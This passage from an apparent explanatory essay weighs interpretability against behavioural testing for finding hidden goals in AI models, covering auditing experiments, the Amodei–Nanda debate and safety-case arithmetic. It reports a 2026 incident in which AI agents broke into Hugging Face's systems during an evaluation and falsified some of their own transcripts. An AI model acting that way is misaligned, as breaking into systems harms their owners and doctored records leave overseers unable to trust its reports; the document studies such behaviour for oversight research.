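Szablewski and colleagues suggest that training a model directly on unnatural text leaves a stylistic trace that makes the quirk easier to find. They suggest that a student model lacks this trace because it learns from its teacher's ordinary writing. If so, tests on directly trained models partly measure how well a method detects artificial training data.

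Assume that these accuracies are detection rates, that a model has a 10% prior chance of having a quirk, and that the method falsely flags 5% of benign models. If the method detects 41.1% of quirks, the chance of a quirk falls to 6.4% without a flag and rises to 48% with one. If it detects only 5.6%, the chance falls to 9.9% without a flag and rises to 11% with one. A developer who validated the method on directly trained models would use the higher detection rate in a safety case, and might be wrong about a model that acquired its goal in some other way.

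The oracles received only activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, so an auditor who could provoke the behaviour might do better. The models were small and the quirks harmless, and larger models with dangerous goals may be easier or harder to interpret. However, the best results generally came from comparing a model with a version that lacked the quirk, which the developer of a frontier model often does not have. Szablewski and colleagues recommend validating methods on models made in many ways, including student models, and reporting how often each model shows its quirk.

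### Amodei and Nanda

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for relying more on interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). His argument was that developers train models rather than design them, so they can't rule out deception or a desire for power by looking at how they built a model, and a deceptive model would try to hide the evidence in its behaviour. He wanted interpretability to work somewhat like a brain scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He also wanted it to be a check independent of training, as a test set is separate from the data a model learns from.

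An incident in July 2026 illustrates his concern about behaviour. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability. A reliable way to read the model's activations would have given the investigators evidence that the agents could not simply edit.

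Amodei cited as an early success an exercise in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a problem that colleagues had deliberately put into a model. Anthropic's later work with the same kind of exercise makes this less impressive, because the sparse autoencoders had helped auditors by leading them to the training data that revealed the problem.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to become reliable enough to show that a superintelligent system is safe. Current methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and researchers have no complete list of the model's concepts to check their findings against, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. Nanda still thought interpretability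 was worth pursuing as one of several layers of defence. In a December 2025 post, which Henry quotes, the DeepMind team added that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long chains of reasoning by agents in complex environments.

Amodei and Nanda agree that interpretability provides evidence that behaviour alone can't. They disagree about how reliable it can become, and results from 2026 favour Nanda's view of present methods but don't show what future ones could do. Even meeting Amodei's goal of detecting "most" problems would not justify a strong claim that a problem is absent. A method that detected 80% of hidden goals and flagged 5% of benign models would probably meet that goal, yet finding nothing would lower a 10% chance of a hidden goal only to 2.3%.

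Several layers can do better than one if they fail on different models. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and two methods each miss 10% of hidden goals and flag 5% of benign models. If the first method raises no flag, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 1.2%. If the second also raises no flag, the chance falls to about 0.12% when the methods' errors are independent, but stays at 1.2% when they make exactly the same errors. A safety case that counts interpretability as a separate layer has to show that it catches hidden goals that behavioural tests miss, by running both on the same test models and comparing their failures.
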